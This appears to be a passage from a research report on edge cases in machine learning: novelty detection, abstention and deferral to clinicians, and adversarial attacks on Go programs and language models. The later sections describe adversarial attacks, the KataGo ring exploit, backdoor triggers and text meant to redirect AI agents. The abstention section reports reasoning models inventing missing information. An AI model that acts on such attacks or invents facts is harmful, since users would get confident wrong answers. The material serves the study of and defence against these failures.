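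An ordinary photograph that contains both a desk and a laptop can make a classifier uncertain because both labels are correct. Output-based scores separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Missing an unfamiliar image is worse for safety than flagging an ordinary one. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary images, output-based detectors missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 ImageNet models.

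They also examined several common remedies:

- Developers can train several models and flag inputs on which they disagree. With more ordinary data the models increasingly agree, even on inputs unlike any of the data, so detection can get worse.
- They can add an "anything else" category and train it on examples. Li and colleagues did this with cups and skyscrapers for a classifier of keyboards and porcupines. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
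- They can train the classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests, but lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent on shifted pictures of known categories.
- They can use larger models with broader pretraining. This helped, but in a hard test even the largest DINOv2 model left an error of over 5 per cent that Li and colleagues call irreducible.

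Calling this error "irreducible" is too strong, because the estimate comes from a simple linear classifier trained on both ordinary and novel examples, using features from one late layer of the network. A more flexible detector, or one that also used earlier layers, might separate images that this classifier could not.

One recommendation is to decide first whether a system should flag a changed input or cope with it. A hospital usually wants its model to read scans from a new machine correctly, and flagging every scan would defeat the purpose of installing the model. Designers of neural networks deliberately make the outputs insensitive to such changes, so the outputs are a poor signal that the input has changed.

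The best reply is that safety depends on catching errors, and a detector can help with that even if it is bad at recognising novelty. In one of their own tests, Li and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary pairs, the detectors missed over 95 per cent of the new ones. But SNLI poses the same task, so the model may have answered many of the missed pairs correctly, in which case missing them did no harm.

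The same reply applies to the blurred and restyled images in OpenOOD. When Zhang and colleagues added them, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76 to 54 per cent, so it probably misclassified some of the images that drew unwanted flags. The reply fails for inputs from a new category, because a classifier with no category for elephants is wrong whenever it confidently labels an elephant.

Supporters of OOD detection can also cite training on unfamiliar examples. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that an energy detector trained on both ordinary and unfamiliar examples has the same ideal solution as a classifier trained to separate the two sets. This directly answers Li and colleagues' question, but only for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training examples. Developers of a driverless car would have to collect those examples first.

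Even a perfect novelty detector would have missed many of the faults that led to Waymo's recalls, because in those cases the car recognised enough of the situation but took the wrong action.

### How many flags are real

A detector can look excellent on a benchmark and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of novel cases and flags 5 per cent of ordinary ones. The share of flags that are real depends on π, the share of inputs that are novel:

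share of flags that are real = (0.95 × π) / (0.95 × π + 0.05 × (1 − π))

Suppose a detector flags 95 per cent of novel inputs and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, it flags 95 of them and 495 ordinary inputs, so 16 per cent of its 590 flags are correct. If only 10 are novel, it flags about 509 inputs, and under 2 per cent of those flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct in the second case, the detector could flag only about one in 1,000 ordinary inputs.

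A detector's AUC on a benchmark does not show how many false alarms the detector will cause in use. As Fang and colleagues point out, AUC compares random novel inputs with random ordinary ones, so it stays the same whether half of all inputs are novel or only one in a million.

The example also assumes a higher detection rate than Li and colleagues' output-based detectors achieved. At the same 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they caught fewer than 40 per cent of novel images. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were novel, such a detector would flag about 535 inputs, fewer than 40 of them novel, and miss more than 60 novel inputs.

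A car that checked its surroundings once a second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. If each alarm triggered a request to remote assistance, Waymo's 3,000 cars would send 9,000 requests a minute to about 70 people. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before requesting help, but consecutive images are so similar that one false alarm is likely to follow another.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Slowing down slightly delays the trip by a few seconds, while stopping in traffic or calling a person is much more disruptive. A system could therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for calling a person. But even a mild response needs a low rate of false alarms, because braking every 20 seconds would annoy passengers and could cause rear-end collisions.

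### New combinations of familiar parts

The four kinds of edge case differ in how hard they are to detect. An elephant on a city street differs from ordinary traffic in many ways, so most detectors have a reasonable chance of flagging it. A shifted setting, such as night driving or another hospital's scanner, often changes the detector's score, but a flag is useful only if the model also performs worse there. A nearest-neighbour score may flag oil on a dry road if the training data contain few similar images, even though the scene is not strictly out of distribution.

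New combinations are probably the hardest to detect, because each part looks normal on its own. In Koopman's example, a construction worker holds a stop sign. A detector that examines only the sign or only the worker finds nothing unusual, because only the relationship between them is new. The probability of seeing a worker and the probability of seeing a stop sign can both be high while the probability of seeing a worker holding a stop sign is almost zero.

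OpenOOD does not test this kind of novelty separately. The closest evidence comes from the network that could not flag dogs because its features did not distinguish them from cats. A driving model would likewise fail to flag Koopman's worker if its features encoded the presence of a stop sign but not who was holding it.

Making the detector sensitive to every combination would instead produce false alarms, because no set of recordings could contain more than a small share of the possible combinations. Even if a few combinations account for most traffic, many harmless scenes would still be new. The detector might flag a red van parked beside a yellow skip as readily as a stop sign in a worker's hand.

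To flag only the combinations that matter, the detector has to represent what changes the correct response, such as who controls a sign. This is much of what the driving model needed to learn. A separate vision-language model could check the scene for such relationships, though it might miss the same ones if it was trained on similar data. Researchers could test a detector on pairs of scenes that contain the same objects in different arrangements, where only one arrangement requires a different action. A useful detector would flag only the scene that requires the different action.

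## Declining to answer and handing the case to a person

A model that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong can avoid mistakes on unfamiliar inputs without detecting that they are unfamiliar. Selective prediction usually bases the decision to decline on the model's confidence instead of a novelty score. Declined cases typically go to a person, so the result depends on both the model and the person.

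### Chow's rule

Engineers building character-reading machines in the 1950s had to choose when a machine should decline to answer. Chow (1957) weighted errors, refusals and correct readings separately, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for refusing.

Suppose an error costs 1, a refusal costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, answering costs 1 − p on average and refusing costs c. The model should therefore answer only if

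p ≥ 1 − c

If sending a scan to a radiologist costs a fiftieth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the cost ratio c is 0.02, and the model should answer only when it is at least 98 per cent likely to be right.

Chow's rule requires the true probability, but a network supplies only an estimate. Suppose the network reports 99 per cent confidence on a kind of scan that it gets right 60 per cent of the time. It will keep answering, with an average loss of 0.4 per scan, when refusing would give a loss of only 0.02. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. This can help only with categories that developers know about, so it does not address a subgroup that nobody has noticed.

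### Coverage, selective risk and a guarantee

Developers often cannot put a price on a refusal, so they set a target error rate instead. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases:

selective risk = errors among answered cases / number of answered cases

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model's error rate on the cases it answers changes as it answers more or fewer of them. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A developer can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk.

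Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a method for setting the maximum risk:

1. Rank a set of labelled cases, which the model did not train on, by the model's confidence.
2. Choose a confidence threshold, count the errors above it, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from that count.
3. If the limit is above the target, raise the threshold. Otherwise lower it, to answer more cases.
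4. Repeat until the search settles on a threshold.

If the method finds a threshold that meets the target, the selective risk exceeds the target with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. On CIFAR-10, the classifier misclassified about 6.5 per cent of photographs when it answered every one. With a target of 1 per cent and δ of 0.1 per cent, it answered 78.6 per cent of new photographs and misclassified 0.92 per cent of those.

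The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It also applies only to the average. A model with a selective risk of 2 per cent can still be wrong every time on a type of situation that makes up 1 per cent of the answered cases.

### Sets of answers and comparisons with a person

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a hospital has 999 labelled scans and gives each a score that is high when the model assigned little probability to the correct diagnosis. If a new scan comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 950th lowest of the 999. The system lists every diagnosis that would give the new scan a score within this limit, and can send the scan to a doctor if it lists more than one. *Benchmarking uncertainty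 quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes an extension that limits the average of other losses, such as one that penalises both errors and refusals. Both methods assume *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Scans from a new machine can violate this assumption, and the 95 per cent guarantee then no longer holds.

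*Learning to defer* also takes into account how well the person would do. The system learns from past cases that record the model's confidence, the person's answer and the correct answer, and it hands over a new case if the person is more likely than the model to be right. Both the cases and the people have to resemble those in the past data. If a hospital replaces its radiologists, the best rule for handing over cases may change even if the scans stay the same.

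### How abstaining can make rare cases worse

In this invented example, a model declines the tenth of cases in which it is least confident:

| | Typical cases | Atypical cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Errors if the model answers everything | 285 (3%) | 200 (40%) | 485 (4.85%) |
| Declined | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors avoided by declining | 200 | 20 | 220 |
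| Errors on cases still answered | 85 of 8,600 (1%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 265 of 9,000 (2.9%) |

Overall error falls from 4.85 to 2.9 per cent, but error on the atypical cases the model still answers rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Its confidence is misleading on atypical cases, because it would have correctly answered 80 of the 100 it declined. The model still makes 20 fewer errors on atypical cases than before, so declining has not directly harmed anyone. The danger is that users will see the lower overall error and trust every answer more.

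The guarantee can fail if atypical cases become more common. Suppose their share in the example rises from 5 to 20 per cent and the model behaves the same way within each group. At the same threshold, its selective risk triples to about 9 per cent. The share of cases it declines rises only from 10 to about 12 per cent, so an operator watching the refusal rate would get little warning.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found similar effects in five data sets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models declined more cases. But on photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell for the group on which the model was already least accurate. On pairs of sentences, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next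 worst, so the gap between them widened.

The model had to detect fluid around the lung in the chest X-rays, and it did poorly on patients who had the fluid but no chest tube or other device. Like the patients with collapsed lungs whom Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, these patients may not have been treated yet. As the model declined more cases, its accuracy on these patients sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

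Jones and colleagues explain these results by giving each case a *margin*, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the model is wrong. If a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, declining more cases raises the group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50 per cent and lowers it if it starts below. The atypical group in the table starts at 60 per cent, so this result does not explain why its accuracy falls. The worst group in the X-ray data also started above 50 per cent, but its margins were skewed towards confident errors.

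Training the model to minimise its error on the worst group largely solved the problem. But this method requires group labels during training, so developers cannot use it for edge cases they have not identified.

### Confidence after a shift

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on satellite and aerial images. They trained simple classifiers on the features of 16 image models, then added increasing amounts of simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to the test images. On clear images, declining to classify the tenth with the least confident predictions improved accuracy on the rest. As the images got worse, this gain fell towards zero, and for some models became slightly negative.

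Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15 per cent, but the models answered almost every image. Models pretrained on satellite images were, on average, more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs at every level of every type of corruption.

Recalibrating the models on clear images left their overconfidence under cloud almost unchanged. A different type of classifier roughly halved that overconfidence but made calibration on clear images about three times worse. Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes in a model's internal features, as distance-based novelty detectors do. They simulated the corruptions and did not retrain the image models themselves, so fully retrained models may behave differently in real bad weather.

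A model's confidence can also stay high when it has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini changed only modestly when the model received a third as many frames of a video.

### Whether large models know when to abstain

Large language models can decline in words, by saying that they do not know or by asking for missing details. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the dog's weight is not given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the versions without it, and often invented the missing information. A carefully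 written instruction helped but did not solve the problem.

Of these, questions whose correct answers changed after a model was trained are the closest to an open world. On those questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at abstaining.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked 36 models 6,000 difficult factual questions and told them to answer only if confident. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and a refusal scored zero. With this scoring, Chow's rule tells a model to answer when it is at least 50 per cent likely to be right, which is far too low a standard for a diagnosis. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly, but gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered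 only 16 per cent correctly, but gave a wrong answer to just 26 per cent of the rest. Knowing more facts and recognising what one doesn't know are therefore partly separate abilities.

These models are now several generations old, but tests from 2026 show the same weakness in models that process images. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three frontier models on 2,079 examples and found that they rarely abstained under ordinary instructions. They abstained when an image or text was missing, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. A dirty camera on a car produces degraded evidence of this kind. In *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), when the test did not offer "unanswerable" as an option, open models abstained on an average of 11.4 per cent of unanswerable questions and closed models on 16.3 per cent.

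The same study found that the models' internal activity often did distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models. Developers may therefore be able to improve abstention by training models to use this internal signal. But an unanswerable question lacks information that anyone would need, while an edge case may be easy for a person and contain no gap that the model can detect. Better results on unanswerable questions would not show that a model also recognises its own edge cases.

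### Deferral to clinicians

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a diagnostic model's answer or send the case to clinicians. CoDoC, built by researchers mainly from Google and DeepMind, learns from the model's confidence scores, clinicians' past decisions and confirmed diagnoses. It does not change the diagnostic model, so a hospital could use it with another company's software.

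CoDoC was tested on mammograms from 25,856 British women, whose scans normally go to two readers, with a third opinion if needed. With CoDoC, the simulated programme found as many cancers, recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and needed 0.7 readings per woman instead of 2.1. The diagnostic model was less accurate than the readers for women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these cases and recovered much of the lost accuracy without knowing the women's ages, so abstention does not always widen gaps between groups.

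Deferral was less useful in screening for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved three of five commercial systems, but not the two strongest. The researchers then trained CoDoC on the test cases to find the most that any confidence-based rule could achieve, and still found almost no possible gain for those two. Radiologists were much less accurate than these systems overall, and the confidence scores did not identify cases where the radiologists would do better.

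CoDoC also worked on American mammograms that differed from the diagnostic model's training data. But the researchers first tuned CoDoC on labelled cases from the new population, so this did not test how it handles a shift that nobody has noticed.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied a similar approach to liver scarring. It reports that radiologists made 73.7 to 92.0 per cent fewer assessments. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most severe scarring, and the model was better at detecting early scarring.

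### The person who receives the case

CoDoC was tested in simulations that used decisions clinicians had already made, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical. Those clinicians read easy and hard cases together, without knowing which ones the system would defer. Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies and studies of how clinicians behave when reading cases.

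In the example with 10,000 cases, the model would get 22 per cent of the declined cases wrong, compared with 4.85 per cent of all cases. If the person gets 5 per cent of the declined cases wrong, the combined error rate is 3.15 per cent. If these cases are as hard for the person as for the model, the combined error rate is still 4.85 per cent, and the hospital has paid for 1,000 readings without reducing errors.

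The person may also get less practice. A doctor who used to read all 10,000 cases saw 500 atypical ones, but now sees 100 because the model answers the other 400, including the 180 it gets wrong. Historical readings cannot show whether this would reduce the doctor's skill.

How much time the person has to respond can matter even more. Geifman and El-Yaniv imagine a driving network that alerts the human driver, who they hope is awake, when it cannot determine how to respond. If the driver takes five seconds to understand the scene, a car going 65 miles an hour travels nearly 500 feet in that time. A remote assistant for a stationary car has more time but may still give the wrong answer, as happened in Austin.

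Some hospitals show doctors the model's answer as a second opinion instead of having the model defer. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini warn in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians often rely too much or too little on such advice. CoDoC avoids part of this problem because clinicians read the deferred cases without seeing the model's answer.

### Which unknown unknowns abstention can catch

Abstention can catch an unforeseen case if the case lowers the model's confidence. For example, a type of tumour missing from the training data may resemble two known conditions equally, and the model will divide its confidence between them. Developers do not have to anticipate the tumour if a doctor who receives the scan can diagnose it or order another test.

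A confidence threshold cannot catch unknown unknowns in the strict sense, because the model is confident about them. A separate signal, such as a novelty score or the model's internal activity, may catch some but would probably miss many new combinations of familiar parts.

To find confident errors, a hospital can have a doctor check a random sample of the answers that the model was confident enough to give. In the example, a sample of 300 would contain about nine errors, six of them on atypical cases, which might be enough for someone to notice a pattern. But a type of case that makes up one in 10,000 answers would have only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the sample.

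## Natural rarity and novelty made by adversaries

A random sample of a model's answers will seldom include a type of case that makes up one in 10,000 of them, but someone who looks for such cases may find them quickly. Suppose a car fails in one encounter in 100 million, and its fleet has 10 million encounters a year. The failure would happen by chance about once in ten years, but someone who knew how to reproduce it could cause it ten times a day. Waymo needed eight weeks to correct its school-bus fault after the first known event. If a fix took that long, ten failures a day would add up to 560, about as many as would happen by chance in 5,600 years.

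The failure rate in ordinary use weights f_k, the chance that the system fails in situation k, by how often that situation occurs. An attacker chooses the situation, so its natural frequency no longer matters:

failure rate under attack = largest f_k among the situations that the attacker can find and create

A long record of safe driving may show that the missing mass, the total probability of situations not yet seen, is small, but it can't show that all of those situations are hard to stage. Nobody can stage a flash flood, for example, but someone who wants to confuse a car can easily hold up a sign.

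### Adversarial inputs and ordinary errors

The best-known kind of adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change. Research on attacks against learned systems goes back to 2004 and grew rapidly after Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that slight changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers have since found similar weaknesses in speech recognition, image captioning and game-playing systems.

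*Position* (2025) describes the cycle that followed. Developers trained models on attacked examples, a defence called *adversarial training*, and attackers responded with multi-step attacks. Developers introduced another defence, and attackers broke that one too, since an attacker needs only one route that the defence does not cover.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that these failures are less strange than they look. Suppose someone takes a photograph that a classifier labels correctly and makes many copies, each with random noise added to every pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the original photograph to the nearest error is

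distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For a small photograph with 3,072 values, if σ is 0.1 and μ is 1 per cent, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original photograph and a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 from it. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change less than one-twentieth the size of the random noise, which causes an error only 1 per cent of the time.

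Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but the ones that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula's predictions. The formula also shows why making errors rarer does little to stop an attacker. Cutting the random error rate μ by a factor of 10,000, from one in 100 to one in a million, only roughly doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48.

Adversarial training does not help with every natural shift. It made one classifier more accurate on noisy and blurred photographs but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones, so a car with this defence might resist attackers better but drive worse in fog. On the most severe contrast test, the classifier scored 55 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary classifier.

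An attacker can also search for failures without altering anything. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. For dragonflies, they downloaded 81,413 pictures and deleted any that a pair of standard classifiers recognised or came close to recognising, which left 8,925. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear, reducing the set to 1,452, and picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. The researchers estimate that people label about 90 per cent of them correctly, while a classifier that had played no part in the selection labelled about 2 per cent correctly.

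The 2 per cent reflects how the researchers chose the photographs, not how often classifiers fail in ordinary use. But it shows that an attacker could find failures with one model and use them against another. Many of the mistakes came from shortcuts, such as associating snow with shovels. Ten times as much training data raised accuracy by less than 10 per cent, and adversarial training lowered it. Better network designs helped more. Newer models probably do much better on these photographs, but an attacker could repeat the search with one of them.

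Natural and adversarial failures overlap, but a defence against one can make the other worse. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) lists several competing explanations for adversarial inputs. One is that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label in the training data but can be disrupted by small changes to the input. If this is right, more data containing the same patterns could make a model more accurate without making it much harder to attack.

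### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its moves. It first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After the researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule, they trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

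This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Its training took 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo searched about 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A rule that called in help when KataGo's confidence was low would usually have triggered too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

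KataGo's developer then started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design. All three defended programs lost many games to new attacks:

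| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
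| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained variant of the ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attack that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program won 4 per cent when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. But creating the attack took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to create the program. Five of the six attacks in the table use rings, and people find the variants about equally easy to handle. The programs learned to resist particular rings but not rings in general, which a novice can learn to do from a short explanation.

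### What Go means for the stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's principle is that complex algorithms work best in stable situations, and Go, one of his own examples, should be close to ideal for them. KataGo's losses do not contradict this principle, because KataGo still plays extremely well against ordinary opponents. But the losses show that a stable world with plentiful data is not enough to prevent failures that a novice could avoid.

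One likely reason for KataGo's weakness is that its training data, though plentiful, lacked variety. A program that trains against itself faces only opponents that play as it does, and they may never try an odd strategy that would beat it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kind of training causes the weakness, since changing the network design did not remove it.

Gigerenzer could answer that the adversary made Go unstable, but that depends on what "stable" means. He tells Fractal that in a stable situation, tomorrow is likely to be the same as today, and a new kind of opponent violates that condition. But a review of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* describes his stable world as one where all possible payoffs are known and the rules are stable and transparent. By that definition, Go was still stable while KataGo was losing to the adversary.

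If stability means that tomorrow resembles today, the principle still holds but is less useful for predicting where algorithms will be safe. Go would be stable only until somebody invented a new way to win, and nobody could predict when that would happen. Judging whether a driverless car's environment is stable would mean considering what people might do to the car as well as the roads and traffic rules.

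### Attackers, ordinary users and pranksters

People who create new situations for a system do so for different reasons, which affect how a developer can respond:

- Attackers want the system to fail or to do something it should not. They look for another weakness after each repair, and may keep a successful method secret.
- Other people adapt to the system for their own convenience. An honest customer might split a large payment because a fraud filter keeps blocking it, and a driver might pull out in front of robotaxis because they always brake. Such habits tend to spread gradually and appear in the data, so retraining can often keep up.
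- Pranksters and protesters want a visible effect. Some have immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them. Others can copy a prank without understanding the software, but the company also finds out about it quickly.

The cones work because the car stops, as a safety measure, when it cannot interpret its surroundings. Stopping is safer in many natural edge cases, but it also gives people an easy way to block a street.

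*Performative prediction* is the study of models whose predictions change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020, and starts from results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. In ordinary training, the developer looks for a model θ with a low average error on a fixed distribution D. If people react to the model, the distribution depends on θ, and the developer needs a low average error on the resulting distribution D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation app that names the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. If the developer retrains the app on that day's traffic, it may send everyone down a different road the next day and cause a jam there. A better model would account for how drivers react to its advice.

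Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but finds that they are often undesirable. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default might charge a higher interest rate, which then causes the default. The prediction is accurate, but it leaves the customer worse off.

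### Whether larger models are harder to attack

Size alone does not reliably protect a model from attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple classification tasks. In classifying film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But in recognising spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about a fiftieth of its size.

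Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from over 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones, but more computing power. They also resisted a slightly different attack better, although no model reliably resisted one that differed more.

The researchers then compared the two sides' costs. For a fixed rate of successful attacks, their results follow roughly

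attacker's computing power ∝ (defender's computing power)^s

where s is below 1 for every model size in their spam experiment. If s were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, though, so defending a large enough model might eventually cost less than attacking it. That projection goes well beyond the models tested, and it leaves out other defences such as separate filters.

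Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data from these experiments. The compute needed to push the attack's success rate below 10 per cent grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much defensive training, which would be a smaller share of its total training compute. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single-author preprint about small classifiers, and Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

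Canale also trained models of up to 72 billion parameters to remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. As with KataGo, a known weakness was much easier to repair than an unknown one. When the training used the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed at four of the five model sizes.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much computing power an attacker has to spend, finds that increasing a model's size helps more against some types of attack than others. Some developers adapt vision-language models for driving, but making these models more robust without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs is still an open problem, according to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026).

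Another defence is to let a model use more computing power when it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, had two of OpenAI's o1 models reason for longer. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, but there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but also found that longer reasoning made them less robust if attackers could see the reasoning steps.

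*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. This would limit how far reasoning can compensate for gaps in training. In Go, more search also lowered the adversary's win rate but did not remove the weakness.

### Making attacks expensive or less harmful

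Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. They therefore suggest training on a much larger collection of attacks. In their nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways to generate attacks would help. Developers could also train a program against a varied population of opponents, or update it while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

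A defender can leave some weaknesses in place if finding one takes more effort than it is worth to an attacker. This condition is harder to meet for a robotaxi fleet because all the cars run the same software. An attacker who finds one failure may be able to use it against thousands of cars, which makes a longer search worthwhile.

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs miss many that occur naturally, and attackers can also revise an input until the detector accepts it. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences for AI agents against text meant to redirect them. The most robust defences restricted where the information behind an agent's actions could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Similarly, a low speed limit for a car reduces the harm from most collisions, even deliberate ones, though it does not help against someone who only wants the car to stop.
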